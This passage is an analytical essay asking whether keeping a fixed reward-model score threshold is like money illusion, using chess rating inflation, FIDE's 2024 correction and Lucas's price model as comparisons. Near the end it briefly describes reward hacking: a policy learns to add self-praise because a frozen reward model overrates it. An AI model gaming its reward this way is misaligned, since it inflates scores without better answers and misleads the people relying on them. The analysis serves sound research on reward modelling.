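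Nolan (2008), in *Money Illusion – A Real Phenomenon?*, notes that lawmakers and businesses index laws and contracts to inflation less often than economic theory predicts, and partly abandon indexing when inflation slows. Money illusion is one explanation, but a fixed number is also easier to write down and enforce. Score thresholds may also stay fixed for practical reasons. A developer might keep a threshold of 3 because it is already in the configuration file and still lets through a tolerable set of responses.

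### Chess ratings

Chess ratings are a closer precedent than money because, like reward-model scores, they predict results from differences. In the Elo system, which the international chess federation FIDE uses, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Adding 100 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. In the logistic version of the system, a gap of 1 between two reward-model scores corresponds to about 174 rating points.

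Despite this, FIDE uses a fixed threshold for its highest title. To become a grandmaster, a player normally has to reach a rating of 2500 at some point and achieve strong enough results in several tournaments. If the general level of ratings rises, the rating requirement becomes easier to meet with the same standard of play.

The level can move because players enter and leave the rating list. Suppose a newcomer starts at 1500, loses 100 points to other players and gives up chess. Those points stay with the remaining players and raise their average. A child who starts at 1200 and improves quickly has the opposite effect, because the child takes points from opponents who are playing as well as before. Inflation and deflation can occur at once in different parts of the list.

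Researchers disagree about whether top chess ratings have inflated. Around 1979, Anatoly Karpov was the only active player above 2700, and by 2009 there were 33. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has studied decades of FIDE rating lists, found signs of inflation among the highest-rated players from about 1985 but accepted that better play could also have raised their ratings. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), by Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth, used a chess program to judge the moves of players with the same rating in different years and found little or no inflation between 1976 and 2009. The ratings alone could not settle the question, just as a rise in average reward-model score cannot show whether responses have improved.

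Further down the list, the concern was deflation. In a 2023 proposal to FIDE, Sonas showed that lower-rated players were scoring better against higher-rated opponents than their ratings predicted. FIDE made a one-time correction in March 2024, adding the following amount to every rating below 2000:

increase = 0.4 × (2000 − rating)

| Old rating | Increase | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 400 | 1400 |
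| 1400 | 240 | 1640 |
| 1600 | 160 | 1760 |
| 1800 | 80 | 1880 |
| 2000 | 0 | 2000 |

The correction raised the general level of ratings and shrank every gap between two players below 2000 by 40 percent. Before it, a player rated 1800 was 400 points ahead of one rated 1400 and had an expected score of 91 percent. Afterwards, the lead was 240 points and the expected score was 80 percent. In price terms, FIDE changed relative prices as well as the general price level, because the old gaps predicted results poorly.

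Any local rule with a fixed rating limit would have needed review. A tournament for players below 1600 would have admitted someone rated 1400 in February but excluded the same person in March, after the correction raised their rating to 1640. The grandmaster requirement stayed at 2500, and the correction did not directly change any rating near it.

Chess players belong to one connected pool, in which two players who have never met are usually linked through games against other opponents. A 200-point rating difference therefore has a meaning for almost any pair. A reward model trained on same-prompt comparisons lacks this advantage, because those comparisons don't link a response about cooking to one about coding.

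Ratings also carry over from one game to the next, and a single game usually changes an established player's rating by only a few points. The overall level of ratings drifts slowly, over years, so a requirement of 2500 means nearly the same thing this month as last month. Retraining a reward model from a new random output layer can change the overall level of its scores all at once.

Developers can keep a fixed standard more easily than FIDE can, because a saved response stays the same and each new reward model can score it again. Chess players improve and age, so no group of them can serve as a fixed standard.

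### Lucas and the reading of a reward curve

A person can misjudge a price rise without suffering from money illusion. *Expectations and the Neutrality of Money* (Lucas, 1972) describes money illusion as "rigorously excluded" from its model. The model's producers understand that only relative prices matter and make the best use of the information they have, but they still respond to changes in the general price level because they cannot distinguish these from changes in relative prices.

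The model has two separate markets. In each period, young people produce goods and sell them to old people, who pay with money they saved earlier. Chance determines how much new money the old receive and how the young divide between the two markets. A producer who sees a high price may be in a market with few competitors, in which case producing more is worthwhile. Or the government may have issued a lot of money, in which case prices will be high everywhere and the producer's earnings will buy no more than usual.

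Producers see only the price in their own market, which depends on the amount of money divided by the number of producers. They would not respond to a high price if only the money supply varied, because they would know that prices had risen everywhere. If only the number of producers varied, they would know that their price was high relative to others. When both vary, they cannot tell which caused a high price, so they hedge by producing somewhat more. A general rise in prices therefore increases production for a while, even though nobody confuses nominal prices with real ones.

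What producers can learn from a price depends on what they know about its possible causes. Lucas gives an example in which the money supply either stays the same or rises by 5 percent, and a market gets either half or one and a half times the usual number of producers. The four combinations give ratios of money to producers of 2.0, 2.1, 0.67 and 0.70. A ratio of 0.70 can come only from a rise in the money supply and a crowded market, so a producer who sees it knows that the money supply has risen even though the price is low.

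Someone who watches a reward curve, the graph of average score over training, can be in a similar position. Suppose the developer retrains the reward model between rounds and the average score rises by 1. The observer knows that the level can shift, but sees only the total. In the usual textbook version of Lucas's argument, the best estimate of the real part is

real part = unexpected rise × V_real / (V_real + V_level)

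Here V_real is the variance of real changes and V_level is the variance of changes in level. The formula assumes that the two kinds of change are independent and normally distributed. If the variances are equal, the observer should treat half of an unexpected rise as real.

Data from Huang and colleagues suggest that the right fraction could be much smaller. The mean scores of their middle-sized reward models had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between random seeds, so the difference between two such models' means would have a variance of about 11.5. If real improvement between rounds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points (a figure invented for illustration), and so a variance of 0.25, the observer should treat only about 2 percent of an unexpected rise as real. A developer who normalises each reward model would have much smaller changes in level. With a frozen reward model and the same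 prompts, V_level is zero and the whole rise reflects larger gaps, though these may come from over-optimisation.

Lucas reports that comparisons between countries supported one prediction of the theory, that production responds less to changes in money where the money supply varies more. Similarly, a developer who has seen scores jump after every retraining should give less weight to the next jump.

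Lucas's account fits an observer who knows the level might have moved but lacks the information to tell whether it has, while money illusion fits one who never considers the possibility. Both may report that the policy has improved, but the first would be less confident. No survey has examined how developers read reward curves, so it is unclear which is more common. Shafir and colleagues found evidence of money illusion in people's answers to survey questions about pay and prices, which is not enough to assume that engineers make the same mistake about scores.

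In his Nobel lecture, Lucas asked why people would remain ignorant of the money supply when up-to-date figures are easy to obtain, a difficulty that applies even more strongly to reward models. He also acknowledged that unexpected changes in money seem to affect production, but not mainly through unexpected changes in prices, as his 1972 model requires. According to lecture notes from Reed College, money has no effect on production in the model if producers can see the average price as well as their own.

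A developer with access to both reward models can get something close to the average price by scoring the same reference responses with each, which takes little compute compared with training a model. An outside reader who has only a published graph cannot do this, so Lucas's account describes that reader better than it describes the developer.

### The case that they are the same error

The case for calling a fixed threshold money illusion starts from the fact that adding 1 to every score for a prompt changes nothing real. If responses that used to fail a threshold of 3 now pass it, the decision depends on something other than their relative merits. In Patinkin's terms, the person using the rule demands different goods even though relative prices and real wealth haven't changed.

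David Hume made much the same argument about money in 1752. In a passage that Lucas quotes, Hume compares an increase in the quantity of coin to a merchant's switching from Arabic to Roman numerals. The merchant's books would need more characters, but the business would be no richer. Adding a constant to every score is likewise a change of notation, and a developer who accepts more responses because of it has mistaken that change for an improvement in the responses.

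The psychology could also be similar. The participants in Petersen and Winn's experiment used nominal payoffs as a shortcut even though they did not prefer them to real ones. A score of 3 is equally convenient because it is a single number, looks like a grade, and saves the developer from collecting labels for every new version of the model. Someone who has used the same threshold for a year may come to think of it as a standard of quality, as Fisher's contemporaries thought of the dollar as a fixed standard of value.

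The remedy is also the same. A developer can use reference responses to convert scores, much as Fisher used a price index to convert dollars. If the apparent improvement disappears after the conversion, the developer had mistaken a nominal change for a real one.

The case for calling a fixed score threshold a form of money illusion is strong for a single prompt or for a shift common to all prompts. It rests on the assumption that the absolute level of the score is an arbitrary convention.

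### The case that they are different errors

Using a fixed threshold is arguably not money illusion if the developer has checked the threshold against labels and has changed nothing since. If 95 percent of the responses scoring above 3 were acceptable, the developer is right to expect about the same of new ones, and a full understanding of the Bradley-Terry formula would not change that. Llama 2's safety cut-off met this condition when its developers measured it.

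Someone who applies a fixed threshold to a frozen reward model's scores is like a shopper who will pay up to $4.50 for a loaf of bread this week. The shopper knows what $4.50 buys and doesn't need a theory of the price level. Using nominal amounts is harmless as long as the value of money is stable, and a frozen reward model has no inflation because its scoring function doesn't change.

The level of a score may also contain information that a general price level does not. If all prices are twice as high in one year as in another, we can't tell from that whether bread was better. Yet in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data, a prompt's average score partly tracked the quality of its responses. A developer who treated every difference in level as nominal would be making the reverse of Fisher's error, mistaking real differences for nominal ones.

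Trade also connects prices. If bread is much cheaper in one town than in the next, traders have a reason to carry it across, which brings the prices together. Nobody can profit by trading an answer to one prompt for an answer to another, so no process outside training aligns the offsets of different prompts.

Finally, inflation has a cause that economists can measure. Lucas cites a comparison of 110 countries between 1960 and 1990 in which average inflation and average money supply growth had a correlation of 0.95. No single quantity is known to predict the offsets of a reward model, so a developer has to measure each shift after it happens.

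These objections refute the claim that every fixed threshold is an illusion. They are weaker against the claim that people can be under an illusion about a threshold, because developers rarely use the same frozen reward model forever and may not repeat the tests when they change it.

### A verdict for each case

Whether the comparison holds depends on what has changed and what the developer believes about that change. The table's classifications are inferences from the economics and from how reward models behave.

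| Situation | Mistake, if any | Closest economic case |
|---|---|---|
| A new reward model scores everything higher, and the developer reports better responses | Misreading the level | Money illusion |
| The developer knows about the shift but keeps the old threshold | Out-of-date rule, unless deliberate | Frozen tax thresholds |
| An outsider sees only the average score and treats part of a rise as real | None, given the information | Lucas's producers |
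| Scores of finished responses fall, but the fixed penalty stays at −1 | Badly designed reward | Prices double while cash stays the same |
| One untested threshold applies to many prompts | Comparing unrelated offsets | Prices in different currencies |
| A threshold passes tests with the current model, prompts and policy | None | A price limit while prices are stable |
| The policy learns to exploit a frozen reward model | Trusting inaccurate gaps | No close equivalent |

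Retraining the reward model is the closest match to money illusion. The old and new scores appear to share a unit, a shift that raises every score makes all the responses look better, and rescoring a fixed set of responses reveals the mistake. The match is imperfect because retraining usually also changes the gaps between scores.

Using one threshold for many prompts is probably the more common problem, since it can arise with the first reward model, before there is any earlier score level to compare with. Calling it money illusion suggests the wrong remedy, because a single index corrects for changes in one currency over time, whereas scores on different prompts are like amounts in thousands of different currencies. Some differences between prompts may also be real, so it isn't safe to assume that all of them need correcting.

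Over-optimisation fits the comparison with money illusion least well. When a policy learns to add self-praise because a frozen reward model overrates it, the error is in the reward model's relative scores. The scale has not shifted, so the threshold is not out of date, and even a perfectly indexed threshold would still accept responses whose scores were raised by self-praise.
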